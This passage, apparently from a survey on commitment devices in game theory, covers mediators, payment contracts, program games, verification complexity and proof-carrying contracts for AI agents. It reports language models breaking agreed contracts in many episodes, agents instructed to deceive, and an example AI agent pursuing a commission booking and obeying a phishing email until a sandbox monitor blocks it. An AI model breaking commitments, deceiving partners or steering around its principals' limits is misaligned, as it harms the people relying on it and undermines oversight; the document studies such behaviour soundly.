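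Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome. To make the follower choose a particular action, the leader must pay whatever the follower could gain by switching to another. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, with player 1 as leader, this gives four options:

| Outcome player 1 wants | Payment needed | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 1 | 5 |
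| C, D | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D, C | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| D, D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 does best by defecting and promising to pay 1 if player 2 cooperates. Player 2 then gets 1 whatever it does, and a slightly larger payment would make cooperating strictly better. Player 1's payoff of 4 is close to 4⅓, the most it could get from any agreement without payments. Randomizing would not help, because if player 1 cooperated with probability *p*, it would have to pay 1 + *p* on average and would be left with 4 − 3*p*.

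In other games, the leader needs both randomization and payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give this example:

| | Follower: left | Follower: middle | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader: top** | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Leader: bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the leader plays bottom, the follower plays middle, and the leader gets 0. The leader would like the follower to play left. If the leader commits to playing top with probability *p*, the follower averages 2 − 4*p* from middle and 1 − *p* from right, so the leader must pay it the larger of these amounts to choose left. The leader's average payoff is then *p* for *p* up to ⅓ and 1 − 2*p* for larger *p*, so it is highest at *p* = ⅓, where the leader gets ⅓. Threatening to play top makes middle less attractive, and the payment makes left as good as right.

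The problem is NP-hard when there are several followers who play the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this even for two followers and a leader who has a single action and chooses only the payments. An efficient algorithm would also solve a hard problem about networks. Given two groups of points with links between them, the task is to find *k* points in each group such that each chosen point is linked to every chosen point in the other group.

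Signals remove this difficulty because the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear, whereas those for a Nash equilibrium involve products of the players' separate probabilities. Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk first showed this for leaders who do not promise payments. The following table gives Sauerberg and Oesterheld's results for leaders who can also promise payments.

| Setting | Leader commits to a definite action | Leader can randomize |
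|---|---|---|
| One follower | Efficient | Efficient |
| Two or more followers who respond simultaneously | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Three players who commit in turn | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Any number of followers who receive signals | Efficient | Efficient |
| One follower, and only the leader has private information | NP-hard | Efficient |

If only the follower has private information, the problem is hard with or without signals. Even the efficient cases can be slow in practice because the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players.

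### Calculating conditional commitments

In these results, the leader's payments depend on what the followers do, but its own action does not. The calculation can be simpler when commitments are conditional on both sides. The designer of a mediator chooses a probability for each outcome, and each player's average payoff must be at least its security level. If the others can coordinate their punishment, that level is the value of a zero-sum game between the player and everyone else. Linear programming can find both the security levels and the outcome probabilities.

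The same numbers can fill the blanks in a mediator's rule, a first-order contract or a program that compares texts. Using a more expressive language therefore takes almost no extra work, as long as the commitment only has to recognize its expected partners. For finite-state machines, the designer must also turn the probabilities into a repeating pattern of actions.

Choosing a commitment becomes much harder when the designer has to respond to a program that somebody else has written. Suppose the opponent's program runs a calculation and, if the calculation ever ends, cooperates with exact copies of itself. Submitting a copy is worthwhile only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can decide that in every case. A designer can still find good replies to many programs, but no general method finds the best reply to every program.

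### Learning commitments by trial and error

All these calculations start from a payoff table. In reinforcement learning, agents start without one and adjust their behavior towards whatever has earned them higher rewards. Zhu and colleagues apply this to commitments in what they call a Markov commitment game. Each step of the game has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and either accepts or rejects the joint plan.
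3. If all accept, the device carries out the plan. If anyone rejects it, each agent chooses its action freely.

The only condition in this language is "I will play my part if everyone accepts". Zhu and colleagues chose it over the conditional commitments of Kalai and colleagues partly because those are recursive. A player with two actions has four plans for reacting to another player's two actions, 16 for reacting to those four plans, and 65,536 for reacting to those 16. A proposal in a Markov commitment game is only a list of actions, so its length grows linearly with the number of steps it covers. The agents also do not need to show each other their strategies, and their promises cannot contradict each other.

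The simpler language can exclude some plans, because rejecting a plan leads to ordinary play rather than punishment. Agents will therefore accept only plans that give them at least what they expect from ordinary play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this excludes nothing, because ordinary play already leaves both players at their security levels.

In differentiable commitment learning, each agent learns what to propose, when to accept, and how to act without an agreement. An agent can also estimate how a small change in its proposal would affect the others' willingness to accept. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

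Zhu and colleagues compared their method with three others in a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Method | How agents can commit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable commitment learning | Accepting a joint plan | Mutual cooperation |
| Mediated learning, unconstrained | Delegating to a mediator trained to maximize total reward | Second-best performance |
| Mediated learning, constrained | Delegating to a similar mediator that must also give agents a reason to delegate | Settled on neither cooperation nor defection |
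| Learned payment contracts | Agreeing to transfer rewards | Mutual defection |
| Independent learning | None | Mutual defection |

Payment contracts failed even though one could have made cooperation the better choice. In this version of the game, a player always gains exactly 1 by defecting, so a contract only had to make a defector pay the other player slightly more than 1. Zhu and colleagues explain that the learners had no specific set of contracts or hand-written rules to start from, and found no contract that everyone would accept. They suspect that the constrained mediator failed because its agents treated one another as a fixed part of the environment, although all of them were still learning. The comparison therefore changes both the learning algorithm and the form of commitment, so it cannot separate their effects.

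The second test was a game in which two agents start at opposite ends of a line of squares. In every round, each agent gains 1 for every square it has advanced and loses 2 for every square the other has advanced. Only the agents using the new method learned to stay on their starting squares.

A third game comes closer to testing the commitment language itself. If one player gives way, it loses 1 and the other gains 2; otherwise both get 0. No single-round plan benefits both players, so the agents needed longer promises to do better than 0. When Zhu and colleagues let them propose plans covering several rounds, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of ½ per round. Such plans would also let players reach the uneven target (4, 1.5) in the running example, as finite-state machines can.

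The method also worked in a game where up to ten agents decided whether to contribute to a common fund. The agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trained agents rejected plans in which they would cooperate while the other defected, so an opponent that always proposed to defect could not exploit them.

### Programs written by language models

Reinforcement learning usually produces neural networks, which other agents cannot easily read. Language models can write their strategies as ordinary code and read other agents' code. Researchers can therefore test program games with agents that were not designed for them.

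Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such code. They asked the models whether each of 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and strategy names, and 84% when they also replaced all other names with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

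The question is easier than the one a program like PrudentBot has to answer. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all cooperate with a cooperator, so a model could score perfectly even if it couldn't identify which of them it could safely exploit.

In the main experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example. Each program received the opponent's code. The agents played ten matches, and between matches they saw the results and the opponent's program and wrote a new program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three goals: to maximize their payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so using deception where it helped. The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player who takes a coin of the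 other player's color gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2.

All three types generally earned most when playing against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, purely payoff-maximizing agents took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable.

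The agents made little use of the language's expressive power. Their programs analyzed the opponent's code much less after the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which a two-state machine can express. In the Coin Game they became more complex, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner attribute this to the difficulty of moving around the grid. Because each match lasted ten rounds, programs could reward cooperation based on past actions alone. The experiment therefore does not show that reading code made the agents more cooperative.

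Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write the best reply it could find to another agent's program. The model revised its code using error messages and game results. The two agents then took turns replying to each other. In three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff, the agents found the best outcome almost immediately. In one of these games, each player gets 11 for the best combination but −30 for some mismatches. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and got worse in the later stages, and some programs crashed.

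These games do not test commitment, because no player had a reason to break a promise. The method would also fail in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads the opponent's code while writing its program, but the finished program does not, so the opponent can change its own code without affecting what that program does. The opponent's best reply is therefore to defect.

Both studies used models from 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Tewolde and colleagues tested more recent models in 2026 but left program games for future work.

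### Contracts written by language models

Language models can more easily find the payment contracts that reinforcement learners failed to find, especially if they start from a template. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 agents a fixed form of contract for each game and let them choose the payment amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, anyone who defected had to pay that amount to the other player. The contracts tripled the total reward in that game and raised it by 40% in a game about contributing to a common fund. In Harvest, where agents pick apples that grow back more slowly if too few are left, the total rose by 33%, and the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13.

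Tewolde and colleagues let models design both payment contracts and mediators. Each agent proposed a design, and the group chose one by approval voting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, largely because weaker models designed poor mediators. The stricter test for contracts was whether they made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. In a three-player game about a common fund, 94% of the proposed contracts passed. In the trust game, 83% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's contracts passed, compared with 50–67% for the other models.

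A group needs only one member to propose a sound design, as long as the others recognize it. Usually at least one proposal received every agent's vote. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, had more trouble after the vote and often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

These designs have only a few blanks to fill. A supply contract must cover many more possibilities, and *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write one in prose. A customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract, then carried it out over several weeks while prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. To measure a contract's quality, the researchers translated it into formal constraints and calculated what each side would earn if each kept to it as long as the other did.

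When there was little uncertainty, the models agreed on good contracts. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three of nine pairs of models reached a contract that benefited both sides. A simple negotiating rule did better than the models. Under this rule, each side starts with an ambitious target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and accepts the first offer that meets it. A contract written in prose can cover any contingency the parties can think of, but the models rarely wrote clauses for shortages or price changes unless the researchers prompted them.

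Nothing in this experiment enforced the contracts, so they were not binding commitments. Models broke them in 16–90% of episodes, even when the contracts were easy to keep. Telling the models not to cheat, or giving them incentives like those an institution might provide, reduced this to 2.8–13.1%, but the models also earned considerably less.

### Separating the language from the agents' skill

An agent may do badly because its language cannot express a good commitment, or because it fails to find one that the language allows. Tewolde and colleagues' results help to separate these explanations, because they prove that all their mechanisms can in theory support the same cooperative outcomes. With repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds, which their experiments provided. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the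 average payoffs were nevertheless very different:

| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with the current partner's own record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Payment contract | 0.80 |

These differences must come mostly from how the models handled the mechanisms. In a simulation where the more successful models spread through the population, the scores for repetition, mediators and contracts all rose to at least 0.99. The gap between these three mechanisms almost disappeared, even though only the mix of models had changed.

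The two versions of reputation are also a small test of expressivity. In the fuller version, an agent can distinguish a partner who defected against a cheat from one who defected against a cooperator. In theory this should help, because agents can then punish cheats without damaging their own reputations. The models did slightly worse with the fuller version, although the margins of error overlap.

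Yan and colleagues found something similar when they let agents in Harvest also choose whom to contract with and how long the contract would last. The original contracts were still available, so skilled agents could have done at least as well as before, but the GPT-4 agents played worse as the number of decisions grew. Extra expressivity helped Zhu and colleagues' agents in the turn-taking game, where short plans could not benefit both players. In Harvest, the agents could already write useful contracts, and the extra options mainly gave them more ways to make mistakes.

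*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* compares code with prose in a single task. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching color for each move. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so on many boards at least one needs the other's help. They negotiate over which squares each will provide chips for. In the code version, a language model acting as judge turns the agreement into a structured list, and both players must approve it. In the prose version, the judge rereads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.

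Both versions use the same game, models and opening negotiation, but the approval step differs. A player who reads a summary before accepting it can catch a misunderstanding that would go unnoticed in the prose version. Both versions cover the same kind of promise, to pay for a partner's move onto a certain square, so the comparison is more about how to record a promise than about which promises are possible. The paper finds that contracts can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves.

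None of these experiments compares templates, propositional rules, machines, first-order contracts and programs while keeping the agents, game and enforcement the same. A test could give the same models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and change only what their promises may refer to, such as the other player's action, text or behavior towards a third program. It would also need to give some of the agents a working commitment in each language. If those agents cooperated and the others did not, the obstacle would be drafting skill rather than the language.

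### Writing the protocol as a game

Better drafting tools could reduce the skill that agents need. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language for agreements between software agents. The language builds on choreographic programming, in which a single program describes the whole exchange between the parties. A compiler then produces a separate program for each party and guarantees that every message sent has a matching step that receives it and that the parties can't end up waiting for each other forever.

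Their example is a bookseller. A buyer sends a title, the seller replies with a price, and they exchange the book for the money if the price is below the buyer's budget. An ordinary choreography fixes how the seller calculates the price and when the buyer accepts, but gives neither of them a reason to follow those rules. Pact adds three things:

- choices, such as the seller's price and the buyer's decision, which the agents make for themselves;
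- values, such as the buyer's interest in the quality of the book;
- facts about the world that no party controls, such as what that quality is.

With these additions, every protocol corresponds to a game that the agents can analyze before agreeing to the protocol. The program specifies what an agent cares about but not how much, because Gopinathan and colleagues expect that no sensible agent would honestly report the strength of its preferences. Each agent fills in its own estimates.

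A first version of the analysis predicts how each side will act by simulating how it reasons about the other. The simplest simulated buyer takes a high price as a sign of a good book. A seller who expects this charges a high price whatever the quality. A buyer who reasons further ahead trusts the price less. This reproduces part of the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad.

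Pact could also help with designing commitments, because it marks where an agent is still free to choose. A seller could replace its free choice of price with a fixed rule, and both parties could compare the new game with the old one. For now, they would have to devise the rule themselves. Gopinathan and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They plan to add equilibrium calculations, checks that agents have an incentive to behave as intended, and automatic design of protocols, and they have not yet proved that the translation from protocols to games is correct.

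## Verifying a commitment before relying on it

Suppose player 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma announces that it will submit CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Before relying on this, player 1 should check what CliqueBot will do against player 1's own program, whether either player could gain by submitting something else, and whether player 2's device will run CliqueBot. How hard it is to predict the outcome and check for equilibrium depends on the commitment language. Verifying that the device runs the announced program depends mostly on hardware, cryptography and institutions.

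### Templates, guards and machines

Checking a template only takes arithmetic. For the best signal in Chicken, the designer puts the probabilities into the four conditions and confirms that all of them hold, two of them with equality. For a mediator, the designer checks that no player would do better by staying out. The work grows slowly with the number of actions. A signal for two players with ten actions each has to meet 180 inequalities.

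With propositional guards, checking whether a particular outcome is coherent is easy, but finding a coherent outcome can be hard. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Every problem whose solutions are easy to check can therefore be translated into this one, so an efficient algorithm for it would solve them all efficiently.

The proof translates a standard problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Each variable becomes a player who promises to act exactly when that same player acts, so the player keeps the promise whether or not it acts. One more player promises to act exactly when the formula is true or this last player does not act. If the last player does not act, its condition is true, so it breaks its promise. If it acts, it keeps its promise only if the formula is true.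 The promises therefore have a coherent outcome exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

Each such choice corresponds to exactly one coherent outcome, so counting the coherent outcomes is at least as hard as counting the formula's solutions. With thirty players and two actions each, there are more than a billion outcomes to search. The search is unnecessary when the guards have no cycles, and modern solvers handle many large formulas quickly.

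Checking for equilibrium also requires a search over the guards a player might switch to. In a group of five, a guard that depends on the other four players' actions is either true or false for each of 16 combinations of those actions. Each player therefore has 65,536 possible guards, even if guards that differ only in wording count as one.

Model checking is the standard method for verifying finite-state machines. Given a system's states and transitions and a claim in temporal logic, a model checker determines whether the claim is true of the system. If it isn't, most checkers produce a counterexample. To test a machine against every possible opponent, the designer leaves the opponent's moves unconstrained. The checker can then confirm, for example, that grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection.

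*Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) gives the time needed to check claims in two temporal logics. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes branching possibilities, such as "on every path, the players eventually cooperate". Checking a CTL claim takes time proportional to the size of the system multiplied by the length of the claim. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single courses of play. Checking an LTL claim takes time that grows linearly with the size of the system but exponentially with the length of the claim, so short claims remain practical to check.

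Ordinary model checking ignores the players' incentives, so Wooldridge and colleagues also ask which claims hold when the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In their example, two agents each choose to upload or download in every round. A download succeeds only if the other agent is uploading, and each agent wants to succeed infinitely often. If both always download, neither ever succeeds, but this is an equilibrium because neither agent can succeed by changing its strategy alone. If both upload in odd rounds and download in even rounds, they also never succeed, but this is not an equilibrium because either agent could download while the other uploads. Their tool, EAGLE, can verify both results automatically.

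Such checks can take very long in the worst case, especially if the strategies are not given and the checker must find out whether any equilibrium exists. Much of the difficulty comes from describing the players' goals with formulas. If two given machines play for numerical payoffs, checking for equilibrium is easy, because the best reply to a machine is the best path through its states.

### Why programs have no general test

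Running a program shows what it will do only if the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result, now called Rice's theorem. It covers properties that depend only on the output a program gives for each input, not on the program's text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given program has it.

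"Does his program behave like mine?" is a question of this kind. Suppose player 1's program *M* always produces an action, and suppose someone had a test that could tell whether any program behaves like *M*. Take any calculation *P* and write a new program *Q* that does the following:

1. Run *P* and ignore its result.
2. Do whatever *M* would do.

If *P* ends, *Q* behaves exactly like *M*. If *P* never ends, *Q* never produces an action, so it does not behave like *M*. Applying the test to *Q* would reveal whether *P* ends. No algorithm can do that for every *P*, so the test cannot exist. The same argument applies to any other property of behavior that differs between *M* and a program that never ends.

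The theorem still allows a player to answer the question for particular programs. It does not apply to questions about a program's text, so CliqueBot can do its comparison. It also does not apply to questions with a time limit, because a player can find out whether a program cooperates within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

The following table lists the results, including some from earlier sections. PSPACE-complete problems need a moderate amount of memory, but the best known methods can take exponential time. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems need doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

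| Language | Exact problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Do the given probabilities satisfy the equilibrium conditions? | Efficient in the size of the payoff table |
| Propositional guards | Is a given outcome coherent? | Efficient |
| Propositional guards | Is there any coherent outcome? | NP-complete |
| Propositional guards | How many coherent outcomes are there? | #P-complete (the counting counterpart of NP-complete) |
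| Finite-state system | Is a given CTL claim true? | Efficient |
| Finite-state system | Is a given LTL claim true? | PSPACE-complete |
| Finite-state strategies | Are they a Nash equilibrium, with LTL goals? | PSPACE-complete |
| Finite-state strategies | Are they a Nash equilibrium, with CTL goals? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Finite-state strategies | Does any Nash equilibrium exist, with LTL goals? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
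| First-order contracts | Which action does a given contract require? | Undecidable |
| Modal agents | What do two given agents do against each other? | Decidable |
| Turing-complete programs | Does a given program halt? | Undecidable |
| Turing-complete programs | Do two given programs behave alike? | Undecidable |

### Restricting the language

One way to avoid undecidability is to use a weaker language. Bitcoin's scripting language has no loops, and Clarity, the Stacks blockchain's smart contract language, forbids recursion and unbounded loops. Ethereum allows loops but charges for every step, so a program stops when its budget runs out. In all three cases, an agent can run a commitment against a particular opponent to see what it will do.

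This does not settle whether the commitments are an equilibrium. For any calculation *P*, we can write a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself. Against any other program, it runs *P* for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters, then cooperates if *P* has finished and defects otherwise. This program always halts and needs only loops of limited length.

If *P* never ends, two copies are an equilibrium, just as two CliqueBots are. But if *P* ends after a million steps, a player can submit a program that always defects, padded to a million characters, and get 5 instead of 3. So deciding whether two copies are an equilibrium requires deciding whether *P* ends. Limiting program length makes the question decidable in principle, but nobody could try every program of up to 1,000 characters.

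Stricter languages avoid more of these problems by expressing less. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes one called Alignment Contracts, in which parties can limit what an AI agent does, spends and discloses. The language is decidable, and a monitor enforces the limits whatever the agent's strategy. But the guarantee covers only events that the language can represent, so it does not cover, for example, the meaning of the agent's permitted messages.

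### Requiring a proof

Ciliberto and colleagues' own system, released in October 2026, instead lets the parties write any precise condition, even one that no algorithm can always decide, and makes the agent prove that each of its actions respects it. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is a routine calculation. George Necula introduced the same division of labor in the 1990s for programs from untrusted sources.

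In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has these terms:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model that both sides have chosen, with a fixed prompt, gives the ratings.
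- The agency receives €300 once all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa.
- The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the €300. To book a hotel or send a document, the agent submits a request with a proof. The Airlock itself determines what the proof must show, checks the proof, and carries out the request only if the proof is valid.

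Suppose the agency earns a commission from Hotel Belvedere. The agent tries to book it, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets 5, which is too low. Asking again doesn't help because the Airlock keeps the first answer. The agent then books a hotel rated 8. Later, an email supposedly from the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to an unapproved address. The agent believes it and tries to send the passport, but again cannot produce a proof. When the trip is booked and the visa granted, the agent proves that the job is done, and the agency gets its money without needing the family's approval.

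A proof must show that the terms will hold throughout the operation for every behavior the tool's description allows, not just the expected one, and for every possible value of the information the agent cannot see. The description must also cover the request, because if it lists no effects, the claim that every possible effect is safe is trivially true. Prices and messages can change while the agent prepares its proof, so the proof must allow for changes during a stated number of steps.

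Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms then hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The contract can end only in the agreed ways, and a contract with a deadline does end. They also provide a version of the theory that the proof assistant Lean can check. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
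- The Airlock runs as specified, and the agent has no other way to act on anything the contract protects.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything that can happen.
- The Airlock's records match the world. If a hotel charges a fee that the records omit, the family may go over budget.
- The terms express what the parties want. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates could produce a useless trip.

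The hotel ratings are another weak point, since a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the AI model. A safe request can also fail because the agent cannot find a proof in time. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often this would happen or how much computation the search would take.

The system also covers only one agent under one contract. Subcontracts and several agents acting on shared resources are left to a second paper. The system therefore does not replace a program game, in which each player's commitment responds to the other's. It can enforce a conditional promise such as "we pay if you arrange the trip", but the parties must still work out whether the terms give them both a reason to sign.

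### Promises whose breach shows in play

Players can also limit themselves to promises that anyone can check afterwards by observing their actions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) calls these ex post verifiable commitments. Courts or the threat of a damaged reputation can enforce them without anyone inspecting a player's program or mind.

Such promises can produce safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave no player worse off, whichever outcome the players would otherwise have reached, so nobody has to predict that outcome. The method assumes that players ignore strictly dominated actions and play games with the same structure in the same way.

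The simplest promise of this kind is disarmament, a commitment not to use certain actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a joint agreement not to defect is enough. In a less obvious example, Alice, a contract lawyer, is negotiating with Bob. Alice gains by hiding loopholes in the contract, so Bob insists on a simple one, which leaves them both less flexibility. If Alice publicly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more complicated contract. Each then gets a payoff exactly 1 higher than before, whatever demands the two would have made. With the published payoffs, though, Bob is indifferent between the two kinds of contract after Alice's promise, so the argument works only if he prefers the complicated one at least slightly.

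Disarmament can only remove options. In a token game, the players instead agree to settle a dispute by playing a substitute game and carrying out whatever its result prescribes. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim part or all of it, either by announcement or with its navy. Without an agreement, each claims only part, and they face a version of Chicken. If each expects to win and get a payoff of 5, they can't agree on any single outcome, because none gives both that much.

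They can still agree on a token game. Each country writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The combination determines a lottery over real outcomes with these average payoffs:

| Choices | Without the token game | With the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Country 1 navy, country 2 announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Country 1 announce, country 2 navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
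| Both navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries face the same strategic problem and should make the same choices. The gains come from outcomes that the countries would otherwise avoid. For example, if one country claims the whole seaway with its navy and the other claims it by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. If a lottery gives the 8 to the first country two-thirds of the time and to the second country the rest of the time, their average payoffs are 5 and 2. The lottery must use randomness that both can observe, such as a public coin toss.

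Token games do not always help. For two players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a token game cannot both copy the original game's structure and improve on it if two or more of the payoff pairs that might result are already efficient. This rules out such a token game for Aumann's version of Chicken, which has three efficient pairs and only one outcome, the crash, that could be improved.

A default-conditional commitment can improve only the crash outcome. The players reveal what they would have done and commit to a different outcome for some combinations. In Chicken, they could agree that if both would have dared, both will yield instead, which gives them 6 each instead of 0. This requires credible evidence of what each player would have done without the agreement. If a driver could change its answer after learning about the agreement, it could say "dare" at less risk. Such evidence may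 exist if, for example, a player is known to follow the recommendations of a forthcoming paper.

One player can sometimes make such a commitment alone. In another example, player 1 would normally choose between two tempting actions, and player 2 would respond cautiously. Player 1 promises to replace each tempting action with a corresponding restrained one. Player 2 then has no reason for caution, and both players do better in all four possible outcomes.

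Finding these improvements is easy for some kinds of promise and hard for others:

| Commitment | Exact problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Is a given disarmament a safe Pareto improvement? | As hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure |
| Disarmament | Does any such improvement exist? | NP-complete |
| Token game with lotteries | Does any such improvement exist? | Efficient |
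| Token game with definite outcomes | Does any such improvement exist? | Efficient for a fixed number of players |
| Default-conditional, one player | Does any such improvement exist? | NP-hard |
| Default-conditional, all players | Does any such improvement exist? | Efficient |

In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when all players can condition on their defaults, an efficient algorithm can also find the agreement with the highest expected total payoff, given a forecast of what the players would have done.

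### Checking that the announced program runs

Remote attestation, in which secure hardware reports what software it is running, is one safeguard against a player who shows one program and runs another. The Airlock relies on attestation, so the parties need to trust the hardware but not whoever hosts the Airlock.

A cryptographic proof can replace some of that trust. If an agent has promised to let a particular AI model make a decision, it can prove that this model produced the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the costs for zkLLM, an existing system, running the language model Llama-2-7B, and compares them with those of a new, lighter protocol:

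| | zkLLM | Lighter protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 388.3 seconds | A few milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check the proof | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

The lighter protocol is much faster because it does not prove the whole computation. The agent commits to a record of all the model's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. This leaves more room for undetected cheating than a full proof. Full proofs for today's leading models would take far longer than for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023.

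*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately. The proofs take about 6.9 kB per layer for models up to 768 units wide, which is small by current standards. Separate computers can produce them at the same time, so the wait depends on the slowest layer rather than the total for all layers. The other party checks that the layers fit together and that the weights belong to the announced model.

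A proof of this kind shows which model produced an answer, but a player who wants to know in advance whether the model will cooperate still has to predict its behavior.

Losses from blockchain systems suggest that checking the code is not enough. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 published findings from 22 security firms with 218 attacks between January 2022 and March 2026, which caused about $7.76 billion in losses. The eight largest attacks account for just over half of that total. Beyer works for a firm that audits smart contracts.

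Stolen private keys, phishing and other deception caused about 49.6% of the losses, but hardly any audit findings concerned them. Even perfect checks of the contracts' code would therefore have left about $3.8 billion of losses. An agent that relies on a smart contract should also find out who holds the keys that can change the contract or move its money.

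## Do templates break more easily than programs?

A commitment that passes every check can still fail later, because payoffs change, new players arrive and the other side may rewrite its promise. A commitment is brittle if a small change of this kind stops it from producing its intended outcome. Three claims about why templates are brittle are each partly right, but programs have versions of the same weaknesses. The claims are that a template fits only one game, that it depends on a commitment the model leaves out, and that it lets one party ruin the agreement.

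### Fitted to one game

Peters and Szentes object to choosing the set of contracts to suit the outcome one wants. In their tax example, a modeler could allow one special law called "reciprocal" and declare that two states with this law exempt each other's residents. Mutual exemption is then an equilibrium, but only because the modeler built it into the law's definition. They aren't criticizing mediators, but their objection also applies to a mediator whose designer simply filled in C as the action when both players delegate.

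The modeler also has to keep adding such devices. If one state should exempt visitors fully and the other only partly, the modeler needs two special laws that refer to each other. If the best tax depends on something that only one state knows, the modeler needs still more. Peters and Szentes instead fix one language for every game, in which players can write the special terms they need.

This is a good argument for a rich language, but it doesn't show that contracts written in one break less easily. A contract that supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma names particular actions and checks for particular codes. If the game changes, the players may have to write another, just as a designer may have to refill a mediator's blanks. The rich language only spares them from asking a court or platform to recognize a new kind of promise.

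A mediator can also reset the values in its own template. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015), the mediator asks the players for their types and computes an approximate correlated equilibrium of the game their answers describe. The designer fixes this method but not the probabilities with which the mediator recommends each action.

Players may then lie about their types or refuse to report them. The paper's safeguard is a privacy condition under which changing one player's report has almost no effect on what the mediator tells the others, so a liar can do little to steer their behavior. This suits games with many players, but in a two-player game the mediator can hardly ignore either player's report.

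### The Stop Light Game

The second claim comes from Sun and colleagues. They argue that agents in some models act as though they were committed, although nothing in the model commits them. Their example is coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players promise to follow a signal before they see it. They illustrate it with two drivers at a crossing:

| | Player 2: fast | Player 2: caution | Player 2: stop |
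|---|---|---|---|
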